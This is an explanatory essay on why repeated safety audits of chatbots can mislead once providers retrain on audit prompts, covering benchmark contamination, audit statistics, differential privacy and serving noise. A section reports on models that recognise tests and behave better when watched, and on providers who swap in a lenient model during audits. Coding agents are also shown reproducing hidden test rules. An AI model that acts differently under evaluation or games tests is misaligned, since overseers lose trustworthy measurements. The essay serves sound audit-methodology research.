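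Balloccu and colleagues give reasons to expect that tested items affect a model's later answers. Researchers usually add instructions to a benchmark item, which can help it get past a filter for exact copies and may also make it more useful for training. They cite a 2023 study by Shi and Lipani, who found that fine-tuning a model on text from the relevant field, with instructions attached, improved its performance even without correct answers. An auditor who withholds the correct answers may therefore not prevent the effect. Some researchers also sent the correct answers, either as worked examples in the prompt or when asking ChatGPT to compare an answer with the correct one.

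### A higher score after an earlier test

One of the datasets in that review, SemEval 2016 Task 6, allows a rough before-and-after comparison. It consists of tweets to be classified as for, against or neutral towards a target such as Hillary Clinton. Zhang, Ding and Jing (2022) tested ChatGPT on it and on a similar dataset, P-Stance, within a month of ChatGPT's launch. In *Can we trust the evaluation on ChatGPT?*, Aiyappa, An and colleagues (2023) repeated both tests on later versions with the same prompts, to see whether scores had risen after researchers had sent the items to OpenAI.

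On 860 SemEval tweets, ChatGPT's average score (a form of F1 on a 100-point scale) rose by 12.46 points with the 30 January 2023 version. With the 13 February version, it was 6.1 points above the original score. On the 2,157 P-Stance tweets, which the researchers could run only on the February version, the gain was 0.74 points.

The SemEval rise is consistent with an exposure effect, but the model may simply have improved. Against this, Aiyappa and colleagues point out that OpenAI's updates in those months mainly made ChatGPT more restricted, and that some users found it less impressive. They describe this evidence as largely anecdotal. The tweets may also have been in the training data from the start, since they had been public for years before ChatGPT existed.

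Their own measurements suggest another explanation. In January they entered the tweets by hand, several to a chat, so one answer could influence the next. In February they used an automated tool that opened a new chat for every tweet. As they understood it, the February updates changed speed and capacity but not the model. If so, the same model's score fell by more than six points when the procedure changed, about half of the original gain. They cite an earlier study that found the choice of session made little difference, but that study used another dataset. Usage limits kept them from asking each question more than once, so they couldn't estimate how much of any change was due to chance.

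The size of the gain also depends on the score used. The researchers had unresolved doubts about some of the original team's figures for the score above. On an alternative score that averages the "for" and "against" tweets separately, the February gain was only 1.89 points on SemEval, compared with 0.26 on P-Stance.

P-Stance can't serve as an unexposed comparison because the original team had tested ChatGPT on it too. A similar set of tweets that nobody had sent to ChatGPT would have been far more useful. ChatGPT's score on P-Stance rose by only a fraction of a point. If exposure alone raised scores, it should probably have risen more, unless ChatGPT had less room to improve on that dataset. The timing also makes the exposure explanation slightly less likely, because OpenAI would have had to collect the December queries, train on them and release the result by 30 January.

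Aiyappa and colleagues acknowledge that their result can neither prove nor disprove leakage. Later work has sometimes cited the higher scores with less caution. The more lasting question Aiyappa and colleagues raise is whether their own study might have contaminated ChatGPT, since running SemEval again sent the tweets to OpenAI again.

### Models that state hidden rules

Scores can rise for many reasons, so a model's reproduction of specific test content is stronger evidence than a higher score that the content was in its training data. Recent coding agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer step by step, have reproduced test content. Terminal-Bench gives an agent written instructions and then checks its work with tests the agent doesn't see.

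Schaeffer and Räuker (2026) audited Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which summarises their audit and repeats part of it, reports that the model stated rules from the hidden tests as if they were its instructions in 23.3% of attempts. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the auditors edited a task so that it contradicted one of these rules, K3.1 Pro kept following the old rule.

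The repeat showed the same pattern at a lower rate. While solving tasks normally, K3.1 Pro stated an apparent hidden rule on 9 of 63 tasks, and K3 did so on 1 of 63. The researchers also wrote the opening of the model's reasoning to prompt it to list its instructions. K3.1 Pro then included apparent hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks, and K3 on 6.

These counts come from an automatic judge, and some of the rules may be good guesses. In one task, the agent had to harmonise a tune in the style of a Bach chorale. The instructions gave no vocal ranges, but K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden test used. Music textbooks give typical ranges for the four voices, so a model trained on them could come close without having seen the test. Guessing less easily explains why the model kept to a rule after the task said the opposite.

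*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also repeated an experiment by Lo and Lo (2026), who made small changes to the requirements or starting code of 89 coding tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the modified ones, a drop of 13.3 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro dropped 15.8 points, from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops suggest that both models had some advantage on the original tasks, but the changes may have made the tasks harder. A developer can also produce the same drop by training on many similar tasks without using the test items.

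The hidden rules probably did not come from queries that leaked into training, though an auditor might read them as proof of such a leak. Someone who runs Terminal-Bench on a commercial model sends it the instructions but not the tests, so the provider's logs would normally contain the task but not the rule. A developer would have had the rules directly if it trained on a copy of the benchmark or used the tests to score its model during training. A user could have pasted the tests into a chat, but that is a less likely source for rules from so many tasks.

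The same reasoning applies to a result in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* about base models, which have had pre-training but not the post-training that turns them into assistants. After ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, answered one question from a benchmark, it sometimes continued with the next questions in the test set, in order and with their answers. Across the researchers' runs, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, along with the reference solutions. In one case it copied a spelling mistake. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval.

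Someone running HumanEval normally sends each problem in a separate request, without the reference solution. A model that writes out the problems in order with the official solutions is therefore more likely to have trained on a file containing the whole benchmark than on these requests.

Evertz and colleagues found that seven other models, four commercial and three open-weight, did not reproduce test items from PrimeVul. They gave the models the first half of 100 descriptions of code changes, and then the first half of 100 functions. None of the models completed any of them, even approximately. The researchers also found no trace of the source projects in the web archives that OpenAI had used for GPT-3, so they think it unlikely that the models had trained on this material.

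But when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,000 full descriptions to test whether it would then reproduce them, it still reproduced none. Evidently, a model can be trained on text without reproducing it on request. Balloccu and colleagues similarly note that the usual checks for leaked data detect nearly complete memorisation and can miss training that raises a score without it. So if a chatbot can't complete an auditor's 200 prompts, the auditor still can't conclude that the prompts stayed out of training. A planted marker gives a more specific check because it would tie the material to the auditor's own queries.

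### The missing experiment

None of these studies sent a randomly chosen set of items to a live commercial system, held back a comparable set, and compared the answers to both after the provider released a new checkpoint. Random choice matters because researchers usually test models on well-known datasets, which developers are also most likely to have found elsewhere. Balloccu and colleagues planned to measure how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 performed on the datasets in their review, but a high score on SemEval could result from training on any of the copies online rather than on researchers' prompts.

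In such an experiment, the provider might also not train on the items at all. If the answers to the two sets changed by the same amount, the auditor couldn't tell whether the items had ever entered training. That result would still help an auditor decide whether to reuse a test, because it would put an upper limit on the exposure effect for one product over one period. At present, the auditor with 200 prompts has evidence that a few hundred ratings can change a small model, but no measurement of the exposure effect in the chatbot under test.

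## When a repeated result stops being valid evidence

A repeated test misleads when the model's performance on prompts the auditor has already sent changes more, or less, than its performance on the requests those prompts represent. Training on the test prompts doesn't always cause this. If a provider trains on an auditor's 200 prompts and the chatbot improves equally on every similar request, the same 200 prompts still measure it fairly.

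### What a failure rate describes

When an auditor reports that a chatbot complies with 20% of forbidden requests, the claim is usually about forbidden requests in general, not just the 200 prompts tested. The auditor therefore needs to estimate the failure rate over all relevant inputs. This is the share of requests the chatbot would fail on if the auditor sent every request the claim covers, with common requests counting for more than rare ones.

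Cen and Alur formalize this by treating an audit as a hypothesis test. They write a requirement as a function *g* of the system *f*, and the system complies if *g*(*f*) ≤ 0. If a rule limits a chatbot's failure rate to 10%, *g*(*f*) is the failure rate minus 10%. The auditor must also make assumptions about the inputs, for example that they come from a known distribution. Cen and Alur note that without such assumptions, nobody can define how often the test raises a false alarm or catches a real violation.

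If the auditor draws 200 items at random and the system has never trained on them, the failure rate on those items differs from the target only by chance. When the auditor sends the same items again later, the change in the score has three parts:

observed change = change over all relevant inputs + extra change on exposed items + sampling error

Exposed items are those the auditor has already sent in a form the provider could train on. The extra change is the effect of sending them, beyond any change across the relevant inputs as a whole. Sampling error is the variation due to chance in which items the auditor drew and how the chatbot answered.

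A repeated test measures only the total change in score, so the auditor cannot tell from it how much came from the model retraining on the test items. Adding items reduces sampling error, but it does not reduce the change caused by retraining if all the added items are exposed to the model's training too.

The split depends on where a change appears, whatever caused it. If training on the 200 prompts teaches the chatbot to refuse similar requests from everyone, that effect counts as part of the change over all relevant inputs. Users get a safer chatbot, and the auditor's only mistake would be to claim that it would have improved without the test.

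### Twelve failures out of 200

Suppose the chatbot complies with 40 of 200 randomly chosen forbidden requests in the first wave, and its true failure rate is also 20%. The provider then trains on a batch of conversations that includes all 200.

| | Exposed items | Other relevant inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in the first wave | 20% | 20% |
| Failure rate after retraining | 6% | 18% |
| Change, in percentage points | −14 | −2 |

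When the auditor repeats the 200 items, about 12 fail. Ignoring chance, the measured failure rate has dropped by 14 percentage points. The rate over all relevant inputs fell by 2 points, and the other 12 are an extra drop on exposed items. The auditor reports that failures have fallen by 70%, when they have fallen by 10% over all relevant inputs.

The usual margin of error does not show that a repeated result has stopped being valid evidence. For 12 failures in 200, Wilson's method, a standard formula, gives a 95% interval of about 3.5% to 10.2%, far below the true rate of 18%. The interval accounts for chance, but it is valid only if the tested items behave like the rest, and they no longer do once the model has retrained on them.

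A bigger test does not help either. If the auditor had sent 2,000 items in both waves and 120 had failed in the second, the interval would narrow to about 5.0% to 7.1%, making the auditor more confident in the wrong failure rate.

An error of this size could reverse a legal finding. Suppose the rule caps failures at 10% and a system is presumed to break it until the evidence shows otherwise, one of two presumptions Cen and Alur describe. The auditor certifies the chatbot only if its result would be unlikely at a true rate of 10%. Twelve or fewer failures would occur about 3% of the time at that rate, so the chatbot passes under the common 5% threshold. It would pass more than half the time on the exposed items, which fail at 6%, but almost never on new items, which fail at 18%.

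The provider may not notice the problem either. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes how fine-tuning a model on data that overlaps with its benchmark lowers the training error and raises the benchmark score without making any of the usual training measurements look odd. A real improvement would produce the same readings, so the developer needs a separate check to tell the two apart, such as versions of the benchmark that it has held back.

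### Four conditions for a misleading repeat

Retraining spoils a repeated test in this way only if four things are all true.

The auditor's inputs must be able to reach training, which a zero data retention agreement prevents if the provider keeps to it.

The model must also be updated between test waves with data from the first wave. That could take months for a chat model but only hours for Cursor's Composer.

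The effect must also be uneven across inputs, which is likely because training on an example tends to change the answers to similar inputs most. *Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that shows how local the influence of training data can be. Several classifiers learned to tell whether a point lay inside a picture of a cat. When the experimenters removed the training points around one ear, the classifiers wrongly placed 54% of the cat's points in that area outside the cat, compared with under 5% for the whole picture. When they removed a patch far from the cat's outline, performance there differed from the overall figure by only about 4%.

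The data removed in the experiment mattered most near the line between the two answers. An audit adds data instead of removing it, but the same reasoning suggests that a chatbot's answers would shift most on requests it sometimes refuses and sometimes accepts, which are the requests safety auditors tend to look for.

Rewording an old test item may leave it behaving more like an exposed item than a new one. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) reports findings from earlier research that even paraphrased or translated test items can raise scores once they enter training.

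Small differences between exposed items and the rest may not matter in practice. With 200 items and a true failure rate of 18%, sampling error is about 5 points either way, so an extra 1-point change would hardly affect the conclusion. With 10,000 items, sampling error falls to about 0.75 points, and the same 1-point change would be larger than the sampling error.

Finally, the auditor's claim must extend beyond the tested items. Suppose the 200 prompts make up a share *s* of all the inputs that matter, and all inputs count equally. In the example, the repeated score then understates the failure rate by

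(1 − *s*) × 12 points

For an open-ended chatbot, *s* is practically zero, and the error is the full 12 points. If a product could receive only 1,000 different requests and the auditor had tested 200 of them, the true rate would be 15.6% and the error 9.6 points. If the 200 requests were the only ones that mattered, the error would be zero.

### Choosing new items from old answers

Auditors don't always repeat a test exactly. After finding 40 failures, they may resend only those 40 prompts or write new ones like them. Cen and Alur point out that choosing inputs based on earlier answers makes an audit better at catching violations for a given rate of false alarms. But it also makes the second round of tests harder to compare with the first.

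Items picked because they failed tend to do better when retested, as happened with the medical questions that ChatGPT had answered badly. If every item always has a 20% chance of failing, only about 8 of 40 failed items will fail again. Retraining can add to the apparent improvement, because follow-up prompts modelled on the failures closely resemble material the provider may have trained on.

Machine learning has a similar problem with *holdout* data, the examples that developers set aside to check a finished model. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that a score on the holdout is a valid estimate because the model is independent of it. If developers adjust the model after seeing its score and test it on the same holdout again, the model is no longer independent of that data and may fit it better than it fits new data.

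Dwork and colleagues illustrate the danger with a simulation by the statistician David Freedman. He took data in which the variables had no relationship to the outcome, kept the variables that looked significant by chance, and ran a second analysis on only those. The second analysis wrongly found significant relationships because he had used the same data to choose the variables and to test them.

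The results of a repeated audit can lose independence if the auditor chooses items based on the model's earlier answers, or if the provider trains the model on the audit items. Cen and Alur briefly mention a related problem when discussing the limits of their approach. They warn that reusing data across audits invalidates basic statistical guarantees, and that the problem gets worse when the number of audits isn't fixed in advance or depends on earlier results. They are discussing repeated audits in general and don't mention retraining.

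Even with new items, repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm. If an auditor tests a compliant system every quarter and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm within three years is about 46%.

Dwork and colleagues propose ways to reuse a holdout safely, including Thresholdout, which puts a program between the analyst and the holdout. The analyst submits a result from the training data, and the program normally confirms only that it matches the holdout result. If the two differ, the program returns the holdout result with random noise added. The analyst learns so little about the holdout that fitting a model to it is hard, even by accident.

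A second method limits how much information the analyst receives in total. If all earlier results fit into *k* yes-or-no answers, there are at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> possible histories. Suppose an analysis has a chance β of misleading for any one history that is fixed in advance. Its chance of misleading after the analyst has seen the earlier results is then at most

2<sup>*k*</sup> × β

An auditor who publishes only "pass" or "fail" after each of ten waves creates at most 1,024 possible histories. If β is 0.001%, the chance of a misleading result is at most about 1%.

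This would work well if the provider learned about the test only from the published verdicts, but a provider that trains on user inputs also has the prompts. Two hundred prompts contain as much information as many thousands of yes-or-no answers, so the formula gives a limit far above 100%, which is too high to be useful. Publishing less can stop a provider from tuning its system to the published scores, but the provider will still have the prompts.

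### Models that recognise a test

The auditor's difficulties would be much worse if a model learned to recognise tests and pass them, as Barez warns. Fresh items would no longer help, because the model would recognise them as tests too. The auditor needs to know the failure rate in ordinary use, and no test that the model recognised could measure it.

A provider can create this problem on purpose. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) notes that developers who know about a black-box test can change the model's answers on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaws. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) gives the example of a social media company that runs a lenient moderation model during an audit, then returns to a stricter, possibly biased one.

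Garcia Bourrée and colleagues ask whether an auditor could catch such a switch by using prior knowledge of the task. The auditor first works out which models it can reasonably expect, for example those that perform well on a labelled dataset it has collected. It then checks whether the company's answers are fair and whether they could have come from one of the expected models. If the company knows which models the auditor expects, and at least one is fair, it can always give answers that pass both checks.

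The auditor should keep the reference dataset private. Repeating a test makes this harder, because after the first wave the provider's logs may contain the examples the auditor planned to use as a private check. The provider wouldn't have the auditor's labels, but it could often work them out.

This research concerns deliberate manipulation and assumes, as a worst case, that the company can identify every audit query. It doesn't show that training on someone's queries would teach a model to recognise tests. That could happen only if the logged tests shared features that distinguished them from ordinary requests, and training encouraged different behaviour when those features appeared.

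An auditor who sees a deployed model behave better during a test can't tell whether earlier audits taught it to do so. The model may instead have learned about testing from published papers or been trained on the developer's own tests. To find out whether audits have this effect, researchers would have to train one model on logged audits and another on data without any audits, then compare how the two behave on new audits and ordinary requests.

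### When the answers stay the same

An unchanged result can also mislead. If the second wave produces exactly the same 40 failures as the first, the auditor learns only how the system treats the repeated items. Its behavior on other inputs may have changed.

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) works out how little matching answers can prove. In its set-up, a company may replace its model after an audit as long as the new one gives the same answers on every audited input. The models make yes-or-no decisions about people in two groups, and the auditor measures the gap between the groups' approval rates.

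Suppose a lender has 1,000 possible applicants in each of two groups, and an auditor checks 100 from each and finds equal approval rates. If the lender's model is flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers, the lender can later approve all 900 unchecked applicants in either group and reject all 900 in the other. This would create a gap of 90 percentage points between the groups, but repeating the audit on the same applicants would still find equal approval rates.

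The possible gaps therefore span 180 points, out of a maximum of 200. Writing 200 points as 2, Godinot and colleagues prove that for a fully flexible model

span = 2 − (share of the first group audited + share of the second group audited)

This formula depends only on the number of people checked in each group, not on the answers the auditor received, so no method of choosing inputs can beat random sampling with the same numbers.

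Godinot and colleagues also tested less flexible models on three datasets about people, with audits that covered 10% of each. On the two larger datasets, simple models such as linear ones left the company very little room to change the gap without changing an audited answer. Models built from decision trees left far more room, and on two of the three datasets the most flexible models came close to the maximum. The more easily a type of model could fit arbitrary answers, the less an audit limited the company's later changes.

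The theorem describes the worst case, in which a provider keeps 200 answers fixed while changing everything else. A chatbot provider that retrains on ordinary conversations isn't trying to do that and would probably find it hard. Answers to similar requests usually change together to some extent, so an unchanged score is still some evidence that behaviour hasn't changed much. This inference assumes that the provider didn't target the test items, an assumption that the audited answers alone can't justify.

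### Better or worse

The example with 12 failures makes the chatbot look safer than it is. If the provider rewards pleasing answers instead, the chatbot might comply with 30% of the exposed requests while the failure rate on other requests falls to 18%. The auditor would find about 60 failures, with an interval of roughly 24% to 37%, and would report that the chatbot had become much more dangerous when it had become slightly safer.

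The changes can also cancel out. A model trained to imitate its own answers could become more likely to repeat both its 40 compliant answers and 160 refusals, which would leave the repeated score near 20%.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a mathematical account of a related loop, in which a model's predictions affect the data it later learns from. For example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains its model, the new data seem to confirm the prediction.

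They write D(θ) for the data that result from deploying a model with parameters θ. At each step, the developer picks the parameters that fit the data from the previous model best:

θ<sub>*t*+1</sub> = the value of θ with the lowest average error on D(θ<sub>*t*</sub>)

In one of their examples, the model predicts a biased coin, and its prediction shifts the bias. Suppose the coin's own bias is 0.2 and the model adds a tenth of its current estimate. Each round of retraining then sets

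θ<sub>*t*+1</sub> = 0.2 + 0.1 × θ<sub>*t*</sub>

Starting from zero, the estimates run 0.2, 0.22, 0.222 and settle at about 0.222, where retraining no longer changes the model. But the estimate with the lowest error on the data it produces is 0.25. A model can therefore stop changing without being the best one available, so an auditor can't conclude from steady scores that nothing needs fixing.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles if the data change only slightly when the model changes and the error is suitably smooth and bowl-shaped. Otherwise, it may never settle. The error of a large neural network doesn't generally have that shape, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that retraining a chatbot will settle.

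In the bank example, the model changes the data because people react to its predictions. An auditor who sends a fixed list of 200 prompts does not react to the model's answers, so the prompts are just extra training data. The theory fits better when the auditor chooses later prompts based on earlier answers, because the model's behaviour then determines what the auditor sends, which may in turn shape the next model.

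Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, extends the theory to feedback that differs from one input to another, which helps to explain why the direction is so hard to predict. In a simple version of his model, retraining changes the prediction *f* for an input *x* to

new *f*(*x*) = *s*(*x*) + *b*(*x*) × old *f*(*x*)

Here *s*(*x*) is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, and *b*(*x*) is the strength of the feedback. Feedback is self-fulfilling when *b* is positive, as when people watch the videos a site predicts they will watch. It is self-negating when *b* is negative, as when drivers crowd onto a road that an app predicted would be clear.

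Hardt doesn't discuss audits, but his formula can roughly model one. Let *f* be the chance that a chatbot complies with a forbidden request, and let *b* measure how strongly training makes the chatbot repeat its own earlier answers. Take two requests that both start at 20%, with *s* at 10%. If *b* is 0.8 for the first and 0.2 for the second, one round of the same retraining raises the first to 26% and lowers the second to 14%. After many rounds, the first settles at 50% and the second at 12.5%.

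Hardt shows that if *b* and *s* stay fixed, the predictions from three successive models are enough to work out the feedback. If *b* and *s* change over time, those predictions are not enough without further assumptions. An auditor who sees scores drift over several waves is usually in the second situation, because the provider may also be changing the training data and the training method.

Casper and colleagues write that dataset biases "can be actively reinforced by testing data", citing a survey by Shahbazi and colleagues. The survey examines how groups come to be missing or under-represented in datasets and how to correct this. It treats bias as a feature of the dataset, however the data is later used. It therefore does not support the conclusion an auditor might draw from the quotation, that sending biased test prompts makes a deployed model more biased.

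The survey does support the more modest point that if an auditor's test data leave out the same groups as the training data, the test will miss the model's failures on those groups and may lend the model false credibility. That can happen with a frozen model and a single wave of testing. It isn't evidence that test queries change a model through retraining, so an auditor can't use the remark to predict which way an exposure effect will go.

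If an auditor knew that exposure could only reduce failures, 12 failures in 200 tests would still let them conclude that the true rate was unlikely to be below about 3.5%. But auditors rarely know the training signal, which determines whether exposure raises or lowers the failure rate.

### Repeats that remain good evidence

Repeating the same items is sound when the checkpoint, memory and filters are all fixed, because the answers then differ only by chance and repetition is a good way to measure that variation. However, an outsider can rarely confirm that all three are fixed.

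Repeating a test is also valid when the claim concerns a single item. Suppose a regulator has ordered a provider to stop its chatbot from giving out a particular person's home address in response to a particular prompt. Resending that prompt is the right test, even if the provider fixed the problem by training on it. The auditor needs to send it more than a few times, because a chatbot that still reveals the address 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of passing ten attempts in a row.

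Some rules forbid even a single failure within a set of inputs. Cen and Alur give the example of a cap on the worst loss over the set. If an exposed item in the set still fails, the system breaks the rule, however often the auditor has sent that item. The auditor learns little about the rest of the set if all the exposed items pass.

Repeated items also give the right answer when a repair generalises. If retraining cuts the failure rate to 6% on both exposed items and all others, the exposed items have not changed more than the rest, and the interval of 3.5% to 10.2% is valid. But the repeated items produce the same 12 failures whether or not the repair generalised, so the auditor needs fresh items from the same source to find out.

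### A bound from differential privacy

A provider could also limit the exposure effect in advance by training its model with *differential privacy*, a mathematical guarantee that one person's data can have only a small influence on the result of a computation. Dwork and colleagues use it to protect a holdout set from an analyst. In training, it would limit how much any one user, including an auditor, could influence the model.

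The guarantee compares two training runs that are identical except that one includes a certain user's data and the other doesn't. For any outcome, such as "the new model complies with prompt 57", it requires that

chance with the data ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × chance without the data + δ

The same must hold with the two runs swapped. ε sets how much the chances can differ, and δ is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails. When both are close to zero, training is almost equally likely to produce any given result whether or not the auditor ran the test.

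Suppose δ is practically zero and an item would fail 20% of the time if the auditor had never sent anything. With ε = 0.1, its failure rate after exposure must lie between 18.1% and 22.1%. With ε = 1, the range is 7.4% to 54.4%, which is too wide to be much use for a repeated audit.

By the same formula, only a weak guarantee would allow the example with 12 failures. If the exposed items would have failed 18% of the time without the first wave, a drop to 6% is a threefold change, which requires an ε of at least ln 3, or about 1.1. If the provider trained with ε = 0.1, the failure rate on those items, averaged over possible training runs, would stay between about 16.3% and 19.9%.

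These figures assume that the guarantee treats everything a user sends as one unit of data. If it treats each conversation as a separate unit, the ε for an auditor who holds 200 conversations can be up to 200 times the stated value. A stated ε of 0.1 could then mean as much as 20, which is too high to be a useful limit.

Using several accounts weakens the guarantee in the same way. Removing one account's data can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e<sup>ε</sup>, and removing each additional account's data can change it by up to that factor again. With *n* accounts, the limit is e<sup>*n*ε</sup>, and the allowance δ also grows.

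| ε for each user | Accounts the auditor uses | Possible failure rate after exposure, from a baseline of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 18.1% to 22.1% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 12.1% to 33.0% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 7.4% to 54.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 7.4% to 54.4% |
| 1 | 10 | Almost 0% to almost 100% |

An auditor might spread a test over ten accounts to avoid attracting attention or to rule out account memory. If the guarantee is per-user, this gives up most of its protection.

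Repeated training similarly weakens the privacy guarantee. Dwork and colleagues note that a series of differentially private steps is still private, but with weaker parameters. If the provider uses the first wave in several updates, the auditor needs to know whether the stated ε covers all of them together or each one separately.

The guarantee is sufficient for a small exposure effect but not necessary, since 200 stray prompts may hardly affect a model even if its provider makes no such promise. The auditor would need the provider to disclose ε, δ and the unit of data, and would have to trust those figures or find a way to check them. The bound applies only to the training it covers, so it wouldn't limit the effect of an employee who read the auditor's prompts and tightened a filter by hand.

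## Telling a changed model from noise and other causes

Answers can change between two waves even if the provider never trains on anything the auditor sent. At least six other causes could explain why the chatbot failed 40 of 200 prompts in March and 24 in June. An auditor can check for each from outside, though some checks need several accounts or more than one way to access the system.

| Cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
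|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Send the same prompts several times on one day | Same-day scores differ as much as the March and June scores |
| Numerical variation in serving | Repeat the prompts with randomness turned down to zero | Answers still vary |
| Account memory | Compare the old account with clean accounts | Only the old account's answers have changed |
| New instructions or filters | Compare the chat app with the API | Only the app's answers have changed |
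| Routing to another model | Spread many repeats over several days and access routes | Answers fall into two groups, or only one route has changed |
| Replaced checkpoint | Run a dated version alongside the current one | Only the current version has changed |

These checks work by ruling out other causes. If the only cause left is a new checkpoint, the auditor still doesn't know whether it was trained on their prompts, on other people's, or on no user data at all. To find out, they need separate evidence about their own data.

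### Noise between identical requests

Chance could explain the drop from 40 failures to 24. If every prompt had a 20% chance of failing on each attempt, two waves from an unchanged chatbot would differ by 16 or more failures about 5% of the time. If some prompts almost always fail and others almost never do, the totals vary less, and chance becomes a weaker explanation. The auditor can check how consistently each prompt fails by sending it several times within an hour or so. Spreading the repeats over even a day may be too slow for a product like Cursor's Composer, which could go through several checkpoints in that time.

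Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, removes only part of the noise. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) explains that a server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the other requests in the batch slightly alter the arithmetic. Successive requests may also go to different chips. When two words are almost tied as the most likely next word, a tiny numerical difference decides which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer can then differ too. An outside tester can't turn off this noise, so they have to measure it by repeating the same request.

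Temperature zero may also be a special case. Chauvin, in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, reports tests of 93 endpoints, the addresses where programs send requests. Many behaved differently at exactly zero than just above it, for reasons that remain unclear. An auditor should therefore use the same temperature in every wave.

Repeats on a single day could miss variation over the week. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) describes a model that answered the same physics task ten times at each time point, with an average accuracy of 0.632. Accuracy varied with the hour and the day of the week, but weekly averages barely moved. *Agents of Discovery* (2025), however, reports fairly stable average results from GPT-4.1 over five days, although responses came faster at the weekend. An auditor can avoid most of the problem by sending every wave at the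 same hours on the same weekdays, without having to resolve this disagreement.

### Faults, filters and dated versions

*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that three server faults made Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025. The first began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model started going to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August made this far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

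The other two faults came from changes on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other exposed a bug that could exclude the most likely next word. Whether it did depended on unrelated details, such as which operations had just run, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic doesn't report how often misrouted requests failed. But if an auditor's prompts had failed 50% of the time on the wrong servers and 20% of the time on the right ones, a 200-prompt wave in the worst hour would have produced about 50 failures instead of 40, even though the model's weights hadn't changed.

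The routing was also "sticky": once a request had gone to a wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. This complicates the check for account memory, because an old account and a clean one might differ only in which servers they had reached. Testing several clean accounts makes it less likely that a routing difference will be mistaken for account memory.

Comparing access routes would have helped to identify the fault. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud, and the other two faults affected neither service. Retesting after 18 September would also have helped, because Anthropic had repaired the routing everywhere by then. The answers should have recovered, whereas the effect of a new checkpoint usually lasts at least until the next one.

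Anthropic's own evaluations missed these problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and partly because the evaluations were noisy. A single wave of 200 prompts would probably also have missed the first weeks of misrouting, when 0.8% of requests were affected, or fewer than two in 200.

Altered instructions can change a product even more abruptly. In three incidents in 2025, someone deployed modified standing instructions for xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. An auditor who sent the same prompts through the API, with no instructions or only their own, would probably have seen no change. However, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that providers also change safety policies and serving systems behind an API without changing its address. A change that appears in both the app and the API could therefore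 come from a shared filter rather than a changed model.

The most useful way to check whether a checkpoint has been replaced is to test a dated version alongside the current one. If the dated version scores the same in June as in March but the current version's score has changed, a fault or filter common to both is unlikely to be the cause. If both scores have changed in the same direction, the cause is probably something other than the weights.

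The dated version is a reliable reference only if its label is accurate. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) treats whether an endpoint still labelled gpt-4o-2024-08-06 has the same configuration as it did a month earlier as a separate question from whether a provider has swapped in another model. One tool for spotting swaps, LLMmap, tells 42 model versions apart with more than 95% accuracy using eight queries. But the 2026 paper cites Cai and colleagues (2025), who concluded that software-only tests don't reliably detect subtle substitutions.

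### The prime-number test

The best-known report of a changed chatbot shows how a real change can lead to the wrong conclusion. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They asked each version whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told it to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and its average answer shrank from 821 characters to about four. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

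Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had got worse. A widely shared reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so "yes" was always the right answer. The critics then tested the models on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30, so that no small factor would make the answer obvious. The March version almost always guessed that a number was prime, and the June version almost always guessed that it was composite. Even when a model listed the divisors to try, it usually didn't try them.

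A test with equal numbers of primes and composites would have given a very different result. Suppose the March version answered "prime" 97.6% of the time whatever the number. It would score 97.6% on primes and 2.4% on composites, or 50% overall. If the June version answered "prime" 2.4% of the time whatever the number, it would also score 50%. The model's usual answer would have switched from "prime" to "not prime", but neither version would have been able to recognise a prime.

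The critics distinguish a model's capability, or what it can do, from its behaviour, or what it does in response to a given prompt. Fine-tuning often changes behaviour without changing capability. The critics made a similar objection to the coding test, in which the share of GPT-4's programs that ran as written fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running, and the researchers hadn't separately checked whether the code was correct without the marks.

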